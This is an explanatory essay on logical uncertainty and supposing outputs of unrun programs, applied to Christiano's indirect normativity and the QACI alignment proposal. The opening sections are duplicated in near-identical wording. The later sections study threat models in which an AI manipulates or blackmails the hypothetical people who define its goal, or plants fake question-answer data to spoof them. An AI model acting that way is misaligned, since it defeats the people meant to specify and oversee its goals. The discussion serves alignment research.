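# Reasoning about the possible outputs of a computation that is never run

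## What does it mean to suppose an output for a computation nobody runs?

An unrun computation is a fully specified program that nobody executes, although its code and input already determine what it would output. People leave programs unrun because running them would take too long, cost too much or do harm, but they can still reason about the output. One method, from agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised reasoners and decision-makers), is to take each output the program might have, temporarily add it as an assumption to what a reasoner already knows, and work out what would follow. A fixed program has only one possible output, so every assumption that it outputs something else is false in the way that 2 + 2 = 5 is false, and no turn of events could have made it true.

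A program D prints 1, 2 or 3 and then stops. It would print 1, but nobody has run it and nobody knows this. A reasoner who has read D's code without working out the output assigns a probability of 0.5 to 1, 0.3 to 2 and 0.2 to 3.

### The program and the predictor

A program is a list of instructions for changing stored values. Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* describes the input as the values some variables start with, which the instructions change step by step until the program halts, and the output as the values at that point. The program is deterministic if each step depends only on the values already there. A deterministic program given the same input always produces the same output, whenever it is run and on any machine that works properly. D is deterministic and its code contains all the data it uses, so its output is always the same. The fact that D prints 1 is therefore like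 the result of a long multiplication, in that it holds even if nobody ever works it out.

The reasoner in the example is a predictor, meaning anything that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about what programs output. It might be a person or another program. A predictor's credence in a statement is the probability it assigns to that statement, where 1 means certainty that the statement is true and 0 means certainty that it is false.

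Nothing in D is random, so a credence of 0.3 in "D prints 2" measures what the predictor has and has not worked out. *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of artificial reasoners, gives a simpler case. The 10^100th digit of pi is fixed, but a reasoner who has noticed that pi's digits tend to be evenly spread, and who knows nothing else about that digit, should have a credence of roughly 10% that it is a 7. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, whose paper MIRI announced in *New report* (2015), use the name logical uncertainty for the condition of knowing a program and its programming language but not its output.

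### Running, guessing and supposing

Two of the three things one can do with D are to run it and to guess its output. Running D means carrying out its instructions, which produces the output 1, and the credences 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are then no longer needed. Guessing means reporting those credences, or just naming the most likely output, without carrying out the instructions. The best guess is 1, which is correct, but the predictor would have made the same guess with the same confidence if D's code had been subtly different and the output had been 3.

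*Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson 2021) treats supposing as provisional belief revision. A person accepts a statement for the sake of argument, adjusts her other opinions to fit, and judges further statements from there. The adjustment is temporary, so a predictor that starts with a credence of 0.3 in "D prints 2" still has that credence after supposing the statement and reasoning from it for an hour.

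To see what a supposition can deliver, give D's number a use. Say that a town's engineers wrote D to work out, from old rainfall records copied into the code, how many pumps the town needs to stay dry. Let Q be the statement "the pumps will cost more than the town has". The predictor knows something about prices and budgets, so it can ask how likely Q is on the supposition of each output in turn. The usual rule for this is conditionalization. The credence in Q given a supposition is the credence that both are true, divided by the credence in the supposition. If the predictor's credence in "Q, and D prints 2" is 0.18, then

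c(Q | D prints 2) = c(Q and D prints 2) / c(D prints 2) = 0.18 / 0.3 = 0.6.

Suppose that the same calculation gives 0.1 for one pump and 0.9 for three. Weighting each figure by the credence in that output gives the predictor's overall credence that the town will run short: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.41. That single number leaves out most of what the town would want to know, which is that a shortage is unlikely with one pump and very likely with three. The town can learn this by supposing each output in turn, without anyone running D.

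Two of the three suppositions concern outputs that D cannot have, but the calculation still works for them. Conditionalization, as Eva and colleagues define it, requires only that the credence in the supposition be above zero. The predictor meets this requirement because it doesn't know what D prints. An engineer who has run D has a credence of 0 in "D prints 2", so the formula would have her divide by zero. This way of supposing an output therefore works only while the predictor doesn't know the output.

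Eva and colleagues distinguish supposing a statement as if one had learned it was true from supposing it as if an outside intervention had made it true. The two can give different answers. *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning* (Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski, 2026) illustrates the difference with a fire alarm in an office building. The probability of a fire is 0.005, and the alarm sounds in 98% of fires and 15% of the time when there is no fire. If Alice supposes that the alarm is sounding as if she had learned it, her credence in a fire rises to 0.032 and her credence in an evacuation rises from 0.16 to 0.98. If she supposes that an outside intervention set the alarm off, her credence in an evacuation still rises to 0.98, but her credence in a fire stays at 0.005, because setting off an alarm does not start fires. In causal terms, she has cut the link between the alarm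 and its usual causes.

The same distinction applies to D. A predictor that doesn't know D's output can easily suppose "D prints 2" as if it had learned this, and may conclude, among other things, that the old rainfall was heavier than it had assumed. Supposing that something *made* D print 2 is less straightforward. The code, the data in it and the rules of arithmetic normally determine D's output, and together they yield 1, so it isn't clear what one would cut to make the output 2.

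### If somebody had run D

Two questions about D sound alike, and people slide from one to the other easily.

One is: "What would D have printed if we had run it?" The other is: "What would follow if D printed 2?"

The question about the run is an ordinary counterfactual, a question about what would have happened if some event had occurred that did not. Its true answer is 1, whether or not anyone knows it. Somebody could have pressed the key and run D. Philosophers' standard examples also involve events that could have happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) takes from Nelson Goodman the sentence "If I had struck this match, it would have lit." Someone could have struck the match, and what would have happened next depends on facts about matches and air.

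If anything, the question about D is easier than the one about the match. The sentence about the match is true only under background conditions that nobody states in full, such as a dry match, oxygen in the room and little wind. Adding "in a room without oxygen" to the "if" part turns a true counterfactual into a false one. The answer about D depends much less on the surroundings, since the season and the weather don't affect the output of a machine that carries out the instructions correctly.

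This holds only because D reads nothing from the world. A different version might do an hour of heavy calculation, then read a thermometer in the machine room and print 1 below 25 degrees, 2 from 25 to 30 degrees and 3 above that. If the room is at 24 degrees now but the machine's heat would have brought it to 26 by the time of the reading, the program would have printed 2. Someone who applies the code to the room as it stands will wrongly conclude that it would have printed 1, because they hold fixed a fact that the run would have changed.

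A version of the same problem arises with Goodman's match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who is determined to prevent a fire and will strike the match only if it is wet. The match is in fact dry, and dry matches light when struck, but this one would not have lit, because this person would have struck it only if it were wet. To work out what would have happened, we need to know both how things are and how they would have been if the event had taken place, and the second is itself a counterfactual.

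A random input can make this worse. *What is a Counterfactual*, an introduction for the online forum LessWrong, uses a dice game in which a player wins if her guess is within 1 of the roll.

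## What does it mean to suppose an output for a computation nobody runs?

An unrun computation is a fully specified program that nobody executes, although its code and input already determine what it would output. People leave programs unrun because a run would take too long, cost too much or do harm. Someone who still needs the output can try to reason about it. One method is to assume each possible output in turn, alongside what the reasoner already knows, and work out what would follow. This method belongs to agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners and decision-makers. It is odd because a fixed program has only one possible output. Every other assumed output is false in the way that 2 + 2 = 5 is false, so no turn of events could have made it true.

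In a simple example, a program D prints 1, 2 or 3 and then stops. It would print 1, but nobody has run it and nobody knows this. A reasoner who has read D's code without working out what it prints assigns a probability of 0.5 to the output 1, 0.3 to 2 and 0.2 to 3.

### The program and the predictor

A program is a list of instructions for changing stored values. As Icard describes it in *From Programs to Causal Models*, the input is the values that some variables start with, the instructions change those values step by step until the program halts, and the output is the values at that point. A program is deterministic if each step depends only on the values already there. A deterministic program that starts from the same input always ends with the same output, on any machine that works properly. D is deterministic, and its code contains all the data it uses, so it reads nothing from outside.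 That D prints 1 is therefore a fact of the same kind as the result of a long multiplication, and it holds even if nobody ever runs D.

The reasoner in the example is a predictor, meaning anything that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about what programs output. It might be a person with a pencil or another program. A predictor's credence in a statement is the probability it assigns to that statement. A credence of 1 means certainty that the statement is true, and 0 means certainty that it is false.

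Nothing in D is random, so a credence of 0.3 in "D prints 2" measures what the predictor has and has not worked out. *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of artificial reasoners, gives a simpler example. A reasoner who has noticed that the digits of pi tend to be evenly spread, and who knows nothing else about the 10^100th digit, should have a credence of roughly 10% that this digit is a 7, even though the digit is fixed. In a paper announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein call this condition logical uncertainty, in which a reasoner knows the programming language and the program but not the output.

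### Running, guessing and supposing

One can do three things with D. The first is to run it, which produces a 1 and leaves no further use for the credences. The second is to guess the output without running D, by reporting the credences or just naming the most likely output. The best guess here is 1, which happens to be right, but the predictor might well have made the same guess if a small difference in the code had made the answer 3.

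*Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2021) treats supposing as provisional belief revision. A person accepts a statement for the sake of argument, adjusts her other opinions to fit, and judges further statements from there. The adjustment is temporary, so if a predictor with a credence of 0.3 in "D prints 2" supposes that statement and reasons from it for an hour, its credence is still 0.3 when it stops.

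To see what a supposition can deliver, give D's number a use. Say that a town's engineers wrote D to work out, from old rainfall records copied into the code, how many pumps the town needs to stay dry. Let Q be the statement "the pumps will cost more than the town has". The predictor knows something about prices and budgets, so it can ask how likely Q is on the supposition of each output in turn. The usual rule for this is conditionalization. The credence in Q given a supposition is the credence that both are true, divided by the credence in the supposition. If the predictor's credence in "Q, and D prints 2" is 0.18, then

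c(Q | D prints 2) = c(Q and D prints 2) / c(D prints 2) = 0.18 / 0.3 = 0.6.

If the same calculation gives 0.1 for one pump and 0.9 for three, then weighting each figure by the credence in that output gives the predictor's overall credence that the town will run short: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.41. This overall figure leaves out most of what the town would want to know, which is that it can very probably afford one pump but very probably not three. Supposing each output in turn shows this without anyone running D.

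Two of the three suppositions concern outputs that D cannot have, but the predictor can still do the arithmetic. Conditionalization, as Eva and colleagues define it, requires only that the credence in the supposition be above zero. The predictor meets this requirement because it does not know enough to rule those outputs out. An engineer who has run D has a credence of 0 in "D prints 2", so the formula would require her to divide by zero.

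Eva and colleagues distinguish supposing a statement as if one had learned that it was true from supposing it as if an outside intervention had made it true, and the two can give different answers. Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026), in *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, illustrate the difference with a fire alarm. In their example, an office building has a 0.005 probability of fire, and the alarm sounds in 98% of cases with a fire and 15% of cases without one. If Alice supposes that the alarm is sounding as if she had learned it, her credence in a fire rises to 0.032 and her credence in an evacuation rises from 0.16 to 0.98. If she supposes that an intervention set the alarm off, her credence in an evacuation still rises to 0.98, but her credence in a fire stays at 0.005, because the intervention cuts the causal link between the alarm and its usual triggers, and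 setting off an alarm does not start fires.

An ignorant predictor can easily suppose "D prints 2" as if it had learned this, and may conclude, for example, that the old rainfall was heavier than it had assumed. Supposing it as if something had *made* it true is less straightforward. D's output normally follows from the code, the data in it and the rules of arithmetic, which together yield 1, and it isn't clear what one would cut.

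### If somebody had run D

The question "What would D have printed if we had run it?" is easy to confuse with "What would follow if D printed 2?"

The question about the run is an ordinary counterfactual, a question about what would have happened if some event had occurred that did not. Its true answer is 1, whether or not anyone knows it. Somebody could have run D by pressing the key. Philosophers' standard examples also involve events that could have happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) discusses a sentence in the style of Nelson Goodman: "If I had struck this match, it would have lit." Nobody struck the match, but somebody could have, and what would have happened next depends on facts about matches and air.

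If anything, the question about D is easier than the one about the match. The sentence about the match is true only under background conditions that nobody states in full, such as the match being dry, the room having oxygen and the wind being low. Adding "in a room without oxygen" to the "if" part turns a true counterfactual into a false one. D's output depends on much less, because conditions like these don't change it as long as the machine carries out the instructions correctly.

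This holds only because D reads nothing from the world. Consider a version that reads a thermometer in the machine room and prints 1 below 25 degrees, 2 from 25 to 30 degrees and 3 above that. The room is at 24 degrees, so a person who applies the code to the current temperature will conclude that the program would have printed 1. But the program does an hour of heavy calculation before it reads the thermometer, and by then the machine's heat would have brought the room to 26 degrees, so it would have printed 2. The mistake is to hold fixed a fact that running the program would have changed.

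Goodman's match example raises a version of the same problem. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone is determined to prevent a fire and will strike the match only if it is wet. The match is in fact dry. Although dry matches light when people strike them, we can't conclude that this one would have lit, because if this person had struck it, it would have been wet. Besides knowing how things are, we have to know how they would have been if the event had taken place, and that is itself a counterfactual.

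Random inputs make it harder to say what a computation would have output. *What is a Counterfactual*, an introductory essay, uses a dice game in which a player wins if her guess is within 1 of the roll. Mary guesses 2 and loses, so the die must have shown 4, 5 or 6. If the roll would have been the same had she guessed 4, she would have had two chances in three of winning. But if the dealer uses one hand for a guess of 2 and the other for a guess of 4, guessing 4 would have led to a fresh roll. Her loss carries no information about that roll, so her chance would have been one in two. An observer who watched a thousand games and chose every player's guess still couldn't tell which kind of dealer was rolling, because the win rates are the same for both. The same problem arises for a program that uses electrical noise in its own circuits, if starting the program would disturb that noise. The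 question of what the program would have output may then have no better answer than a probability, even though the run itself is possible.

### If D had printed something else

"What would follow if D printed 2?" is a different sort of question, because D could output 2 only if a piece of mathematics came out differently, and nobody could have brought that about by pressing a key. A screen could show a 2 if the machine had a fault or a prankster had altered the code. But in the first case the machine would have failed to carry out D, and in the second it would have carried out some other program.

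*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) presents the puzzle in its simplest form. It deals with agents whose decisions are the outputs of a fixed process, which can be written as a function f applied to a situation x. While deciding, the agent has to consider what would happen if f(x) = c, even though the process can only output b. *my intuitions on counterlogical reasoning* calls such problems "counterlogical", since the agent imagines a fact of logic being different. Another name is logical counterfactual. Philosophers call any conditional whose "if" part is impossible a counterpossible.

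Some related questions are consistent, including one about how the input would have to change. *The Path Not Taken* (2026) defines a task in which the solver gets a program, the input it ran on and some other behaviour, and has to find a changed input that would produce that behaviour. For D, this would mean asking which rainfall records would have led to a 2. That question is sensible and may well have an answer, but the answer would be about a town with different weather, and the engineers wanted to know about the weather they had.

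The other consistent question concerns the code. Icard defines an intervention on a program as an operation that holds chosen variables at chosen values while the rest of the program runs as before. The result is a new program. Holding D's printed number at 2 gives a program that prints 2 without contradiction, but that program is not D. The choice of variables also matters a good deal. In one of Icard's examples, two neighbours, Bea and Cam, would each set out to help Alf unless the other was already on the way. If only Alf's being in trouble is held true, the program halts with both of them going. If Bea's going is also held true from the start, it halts with Cam staying at home, even though Bea's going was part of the first result. Similarly, someone could make D's code print 2 by overwriting the number in the last line or by changing a rainfall total a thousand lines earlier. The two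 altered programs may differ in everything else they compute, and "if D printed 2" does not specify which one to consider.

The standard method for evaluating ordinary counterfactuals does not settle the question either. Icard takes the method from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation. It has three steps: infer the background facts from what actually happened, intervene to make the "if" part true, and follow the consequences forward. In the match example, the background is dry wood and ordinary air, the intervention is striking the match, and the consequence is a flame. In the case of D, the background includes D's code, which already determines that the output is 1. Supposing a different output would require changing the code, and then we would be reasoning about a different computation.

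One problem for the method is that its suppositions may not make sense. An ignorant predictor can put "D prints 2" into the formula for conditional credence and get a number, such as the 0.6 for the pumps. But that number may not be right about anything, because the supposition contradicts D's code, as a cleverer predictor would have seen.

The other problem is how the predictor gets its credences. A first look at the code gave 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. To improve on these, the predictor has to examine the code more closely, for example by tracing a loop, working out an intermediate total or ruling out the 3. If it traces every step, it has run D. This saves no time if the engineers left D unrun because it was slow, and if they left it unrun because running it was dangerous, the predictor may now pose the same danger.

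## Why reason from possible outputs instead of computing the answer?

The town in the pump example needs D's output only to decide what to build, and it may be able to decide well enough without it. Suppose the town can afford one of three schemes. Scheme X is designed for one pump and scheme Z for two, and each is worthless if its number is wrong. Scheme Y is an embankment, which needs no pumps and is moderately useful whatever D prints. The table shows each scheme's score under each supposed output.

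| Scheme | If D prints 1 | If D prints 2 | If D prints 3 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Z | 0 | 12 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The town gets each expected score by weighting with the predictor's credences, as it did for the risk of running short of money. For any action a,

score(a) = Σₒ P(D = o) × score(a if D = o),

where o runs over the possible outputs. For scheme X this is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 5. The embankment comes out ahead with 6, so the town should build it. X would in fact have been better, but nobody in the town can know that without D's output.

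If the town ran D first, it would choose X after a 1, Z after a 2 and Y after a 3. Its average score would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.8, which is 3.8 more than it can expect without running D. If the machine time, delay or damage from a run would outweigh that gain, the town does better to build the embankment without running D.

The predictor can also recover some of the 3.8 by working out part of what D does. Suppose a short proof would settle whether D prints 1. The chance that it does is 0.5, and then X scores 10. Otherwise the credences in 2 and 3 rise to 0.6 and 0.4, and Z becomes the best choice with 7.2. The average is 8.6, so the proof is worth 2.6. A proof that settled only whether D prints 3 would be worth just 0.2, because it would usually leave the town unsure between one pump and two.

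The town could run D, but two proposals for giving an artificial agent its goal apply the same reasoning to programs that no physical computer could run.

### A goal that a modelled person would choose

Anyone who builds an AI to pursue a goal has to write the goal down, but nobody knows how to write down what people value. Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gets around this by defining the goal as whatever a specified process of reflection would conclude. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to specify such a process in purely mathematical terms.

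The process consists of H, a mathematical model of a particular person's brain, and T, a computer with unlimited memory and speed. H is defined as the model that a brute-force search would find to explain neuroimaging data. Describing an ordinary programming language running with unlimited memory would be enough to define T, according to *formalizing value extrapolation*, the LessWrong post in which Christiano presented the idea. The modelled person sits at this computer and takes as long as needed to think about what the AI should want.

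Christiano expected the person to begin by making a pleasant place to work. They might then create colleagues by copying themselves, emulating other people, or simulating whole worlds like Earth and finding people there. Eventually the group returns a result that defines U, the utility the AI is to maximise. The result is easiest to think of as a utility function, a rule that gives each way the world might go a number for how good it is. In Christiano's own version, the process returns a single number, which the AI tries to make high.

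Nobody could run this computation, because the search for H alone would go through an astronomical number of candidate brains, and T would then have to simulate worlds. Christiano was willing to cut off any program after, say, a million years to protect the person from accidental infinite loops. He did not want even that limit to be permanent, because the deliberators should eventually be able to run subroutines of any length.

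*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), an essay that criticises the proposal, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which can be defined in one line but is hopeless to find by counting. The comparison supports Christiano more than it may seem to, because mathematicians can say a great deal about this number without counting. For example, the prime number theorem implies that roughly one in 9 × 10^29 of the integers below the limit is prime. But nobody has a comparable theorem about what a person would conclude after a very long time with an unlimited computer.

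The AI cannot compute U, so it has to rely on rougher reasoning, but it can still have well-founded beliefs about which actions U would rank low. If people can see that a reflective person would be very unlikely to endorse torture, an AI that reasons as well as people do can see it too, and can avoid torturing anyone without knowing the rest of U. In the formula, the program D is now the whole process of reflection, each o is a result it might return, and torture scores badly under nearly every o to which the AI gives much credence.

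A critic on LessWrong challenged the assumption that an AI can do any reasoning about U that people can. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from some data, and nobody knows how to recover the data from it except by trying every possibility. Suppose the definition of H replaced the neuroimaging data with a hash of it and an instruction to recover the data by brute force. U would be the same mathematical object, and people would be just as confident that torture is bad according to U. But an AI that couldn't break the hash would learn nothing about this from the formal definition.

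The proposed answer was that the AI could use people's knowledge of one another, by imitating how they reason or by asking them. The critic doubted this because the AI would need a usable model of a human before it could imitate human reasoning, and it isn't clear what it could ask about torture when nobody knows how to formalise the word. I think the hash case is somewhat artificial, because an AI that can read ordinary text about the proposal would know whose brain the data came from. But then it relies on outside evidence about what the mathematics describes, and the precision of the definition helps little.

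Christiano came to share part of this doubt. He later helped write a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. Comparing the report's new definition of utility with the 2012 version, he said his basic concern about the older one was that an AI might be able to acquire power but unable to reason about such an abstract definition. A smaller concern was that the definition depends on hypothetical people in a situation very unlike real life, who might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours.

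The ARC definition relies instead on people whom the AI defends in futures it might bring about. Predicting what those people would say combines easy predictions about humans with predictions about the future that any power-seeking AI has to make anyway. But the questioner who had prompted the comparison pointed out that the people at the end of a long chain of delegation might live in a future that the AI considers very unlikely, and so has no practical need to understand. Christiano himself doubted that the strongest form of the idea could work. People might realise that something in their past had gone wrong but keep quiet, because a correction would lead the AI to choose a different future without them in it.

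Other complaints about the 2012 process would apply even if the AI could predict its output perfectly. *extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that Christiano formalised a way of handing the problem to simulated people but did not solve it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that seemingly technical choices about the model are ethical choices. For example, hunger makes people less charitable, which is a reason to leave it out of the model, but a person who had never been hungry might have less sympathy for those who are.

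Christiano would probably accept much of this. He presented the delegation as an advantage, because people who face a catastrophe soon can leave the philosophy to someone with more time. He described the 2012 proposal as the first precisely specified goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he said it was not an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

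### A question that somebody could have received

Tamsin Leake's QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), which she developed in 2022 and 2023, replaces the modelled brain and the unlimited computer with a real person. A computer generates the question, a large block of random data, perhaps a gigabyte, and shows it to the person. Some time later the person saves a block of data of their own as the answer. Neither block has to mean anything, because they are used only to identify a place and time. A gigabyte of random data can do this because it is so unlikely to turn up anywhere else.

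The AI's goal then refers to what the answer would have been if the question had been different. Instead of the random data, the person would have found a readable request, such as "return a good scoring of actions", padded to the same length. They would have worked on it during the interval and saved their result. If they needed longer, they could have saved a mathematical expression that refers to another interval, with their notes as the new question. A chain of such intervals could give them as much thinking time as they wanted.

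This partly addresses Christiano's smaller concern, since the person is in an ordinary room and not inside an imaginary computer. But the real question was noise, so anyone who finds a readable request on the screen can infer that they are in the hypothetical.

Leake and Persson defined the plan mathematically in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. Their definition starts from hypotheses about the universe's initial state and physics, and runs each one forward. It then considers pairs of programs. One program extracts the question from a state of the world, and the other replaces the question with a different block without changing anything else. The definition gives more weight to simple, fast pairs and to altered worlds that share more of their past with the original. It then runs each altered world forward to find the answer.

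Evaluating all this exactly would require a computer to simulate universes from their beginnings many times. An earlier post, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, calls its version "highly uncomputable" and suggests approximating it with something like logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted.

Leake defends relying on guesswork in a dialogue between characters from the anime series *Evangelion*. One character imagines a mathematical expression that describes every world that starts from a simple state and eventually leads to the room they are in, with the same three people in it. The question is whether the boy Shinji is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle. Computing the answer would require simulating the history of the universe, but anybody who knows Shinji can make a sensible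 guess. Another character objects that people can guess about Shinji because they are people. The reply is that the AI could ask a person, so reasonable guesses are at least available to it.

The Shinji example is good but easy, because people can guess what is on his mind from ordinary experience of boys and their fathers. The way someone would choose to score actions after a thousand intervals is much further from anything people have experience predicting.

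QACI contains two different kinds of supposition. The first is that the question was a readable request. This is an ordinary counterfactual, like supposing that Goodman's match had been struck, because the random generator could have produced other data. The second is that the whole mathematical expression has some particular value, which is a supposition about a computation that is never run.

### Scoring actions, and where the uncertainty goes

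Christiano's AI uses a utility function to evaluate the consequences of its actions. Leake's AI is given an expression for a function that scores every available action between 0 and 1. It returns the highest-scoring action it can find, then stops. The action might be a command for a Linux computer. Leake expects a capable system to use its single command to build and launch a better AI suited to acting in the world over time.

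Leake and Persson considered having the person in the hypothetical return a utility function over worlds instead, but saw no benefit in it. Christiano had discussed a similar shift in *Indirect decision theory*. He was unsure whether maximising a score for actions can satisfactorily replace maximising the utility of the resulting world, because maximising utility may be a useful principle for organising a whole system. The issue is less pressing for a one-shot AI, though the system it builds may still need such a principle.

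The mathematics contains some uncertainty of its own. It does not say which universe is ours, so it averages over hypotheses:

S(a) = Σₕ P(h) × (score of a under hypothesis h).

These hypotheses cover facts about the world and the AI's location in it. Leake deliberately leaves out uncertainty about logic. The definition includes both the weights P(h) and the scores, so S(a) is a fixed number for each action. The AI has credences about that number. If it has a credence of 0.7 that a command scores 0.9 and 0.3 that it scores 0.2, its estimate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. This is the town's formula with the program that computes S(a) in place of D.

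The advantage of this arrangement is that the goal, S(a), stays fixed even if the AI's estimate of 0.69 changes as it gets better at mathematics. If the definition had included somebody's probabilities for unproved statements, the AI would have been maximising a score that reflected that reasoner's ignorance, and it would have been supposed to keep doing so even if a later proof showed the score to be mistaken. The drawback is that the definition doesn't specify how to form credences about S(a). That is a separate problem, and an AI with a perfectly specified S and poor credences will choose bad actions.

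QACI is still only a specification. Leake and Persson describe it as having most of the critical details filled in, but they leave some choices open, including how to combine the scoring functions from different hypotheses. The plan also depends on an AI that will faithfully search for high-scoring answers to a mathematical problem, and it does not include a way to build one. Orthogonal, the European nonprofit where Leake did this work, said at its launch that QACI was its main agenda and that it expected significant progress within months to years.

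### Can the agent influence the people who define its goal?

The formula uses P(D = o), a credence that is the same for every action. This is clearly right for the pumps, because choosing scheme Z does not affect the old rainfall. It is less clearly right when D describes people who know that an agent exists and are deciding what it should want.

One of the first commenters on *formalizing value extrapolation* warned that an AI maximising U might influence how U is defined. The AI would do best if U were very easy to maximise. It cannot send the hypothetical person a message, but the person may try to predict what it would do, and their conclusions would then depend on its behaviour. The AI might therefore choose its behaviour so that a person who predicted it would define an easy goal. The commenter called this influence without any chain of cause and effect "acausal control", and on reflection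 thought it a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

Another commenter replied that the program that defines the goal should take no input, so that the AI has no control over it. The program should also avoid running the AI internally, but this adds no new problem because the deliberators have to avoid running dangerous AIs anyway. The first commenter accepted the point. Leake's program is likewise deterministic and ignores all input, so that the AI cannot change its true result.

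The safeguard blocks every ordinary way for the AI to influence the output, because nothing it types, builds or threatens can alter what a fixed program would output. But a program that takes no input can still contain information about the AI. D, for example, takes no input, but its code is full of rainfall records. Somebody could put the AI's code into a program in the same way, or the program could arrive at that code by simulating a world in which somebody writes it.

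Suppose that the engineers had built a copy of the predictor's decision procedure into D, and that D consulted it. If the predictor was going to choose X, D would very probably print 1, and if it was going to choose Z, D would very probably print 2. Put both probabilities at 0.9. The credence in each output now depends on the choice, so the formula needs P(D = o | a) where it had P(D = o):

- X scores 0.9 × 10 = 9.
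- Z scores 0.9 × 12 = 10.8.
- Y still scores 6.

The predictor chooses Z and expects D's output to confirm that choice. It has learned nothing about the rainfall, and the town may well flood. No signal entered D, but the predictor and the copy inside D follow the same procedure on the same facts, so they reach the same result. A predictor that kept its old credences whatever it chose would have ignored this connection and built the embankment. Whether an agent exploits such a connection depends on how it reasons about copies of itself, which a ban on input doesn't change.

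The no-input reply therefore works only if the deliberators don't model the agent, or model it without letting its behaviour sway them. Christiano wanted them to let its behaviour influence them once they were powerful enough, because that was how they would control the AI. His version almost requires this. If the process returns a single number that doesn't depend on what the AI does, the AI has no reason to prefer one action to another. The deliberators have to predict the AI's behaviour and set the number accordingly. Christiano hoped they could use this to direct the AI in detail, for example by rewarding it for replacing itself with a different sort of agent.

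One participant in the discussion tried to separate the influence Christiano needed the AI to have from the influence everyone feared. The AI may affect the value of U, as any agent with a goal does, but it must not affect the researchers while they prepare the definition of U. Another participant doubted that the researchers would keep to this limit, since they would have good reason to predict what the AI would do under each candidate definition before choosing one. That seems right, as it is hard to see how careful researchers could avoid making such predictions.

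The same discussion also describes the arrangement more hopefully, as a trade. The deliberators care about our world but can affect only the number, which is all the AI cares about. The AI can act in our world, so each side can give the other what it wants if each can predict the other. But parties who can trade by predicting each other may also be able to threaten each other. *an argument against indirect normativity* mentions a further objection that Christiano agreed was serious. The post omits the details because they involved a topic that LessWrong had banned, and much of the discussion below it is about blackmail. One commenter answered that the deliberators can notice any danger that we can notice now, and can refuse to bargain until they understand how to do it safely.

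QACI has versions of this problem too. In the rough sketch, the hypothetical person learns which action they are scoring. An action can be a long string of text, so a search for high-scoring actions could select text that manipulates the person reading it. The later formalisation prevents this by giving the person a fixed request and having them return one scoring function for all actions. But the person can still reason about the AI, because they are meant to know the whole plan, and the data that accompanies the definition will probably include the AI's code.

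The AI might also interfere with how the definition identifies the person. The definition involves searching simulated universes for the question and the answer, and those universes contain the AI and its later actions. If the AI filled its future with imitation questions and answers, the search could find an answer that the AI produced. Leake and Persson therefore require the question to come before a second block of identifying data, which the makers produce before they launch the AI. The answer must also carry a signature that the makers can compute but, they hope, the AI cannot.

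The deliberators do have one large advantage in Christiano's version. With unlimited computing power, they can run the agent in full and see what it would do, while the agent can only guess about them. If the agent has little idea how they would respond to its behaviour, it has little to exploit. But the method depends on the agent predicting well, and this protection weakens as its predictions improve. It would be safer for the deliberators to settle the definition before they model the agent at all. Since they are free to run whatever they like, the people who set up the process would have to choose deliberators they could trust to wait.

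## How can a predictor hold beliefs about an output it has not computed?

Christiano's AI and Leake's would both need credences about the result of a computation too large for any computer to run, but neither proposal includes a rule for forming them. Ordinary probability theory doesn't supply a usable one, because its axioms forbid the credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 that the predictor has about D. They allow only a credence of 1 in "D prints 1" and 0 in the alternatives, so the predictor would have to know the answer already.

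### Certainty about everything that logic settles

The trouble comes from the rule that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Rain implies clouds, for example, so nobody should be more confident of rain than of clouds. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to a digit of pi, and the same steps work for D. "D prints 1" is a mathematical truth, and every mathematical statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies "D prints 1". The predictor has credence 1 in "1 + 1 = 2", so it must also have credence 1 in "D prints 1" and credence 0 in the outputs 2 and 3.

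Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. A reasoner who meets it can be unsure about tomorrow's weather, but not about anything that a proof could settle. Soares (2016) concedes in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that there is an easy way around it, which is to name one variable "φ" and another "not φ" and let them vary independently. The result is a valid probability distribution, but it doesn't help with reasoning about logic because it can make both a statement and its negation likely.

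The traditional defence of the axioms uses bets. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out, and a rational person's credences should never lead them to accept one. A predictor with a credence of 0.3 in "D prints 2" will pay 30 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if D prints 2. D doesn't print 2, so the ticket is worthless in every possible circumstance, and by this standard the predictor is irrational. But a bookmaker who has run D can sell such tickets to anyone who hasn't, and it seems harsh to call every buyer irrational for not having run D.

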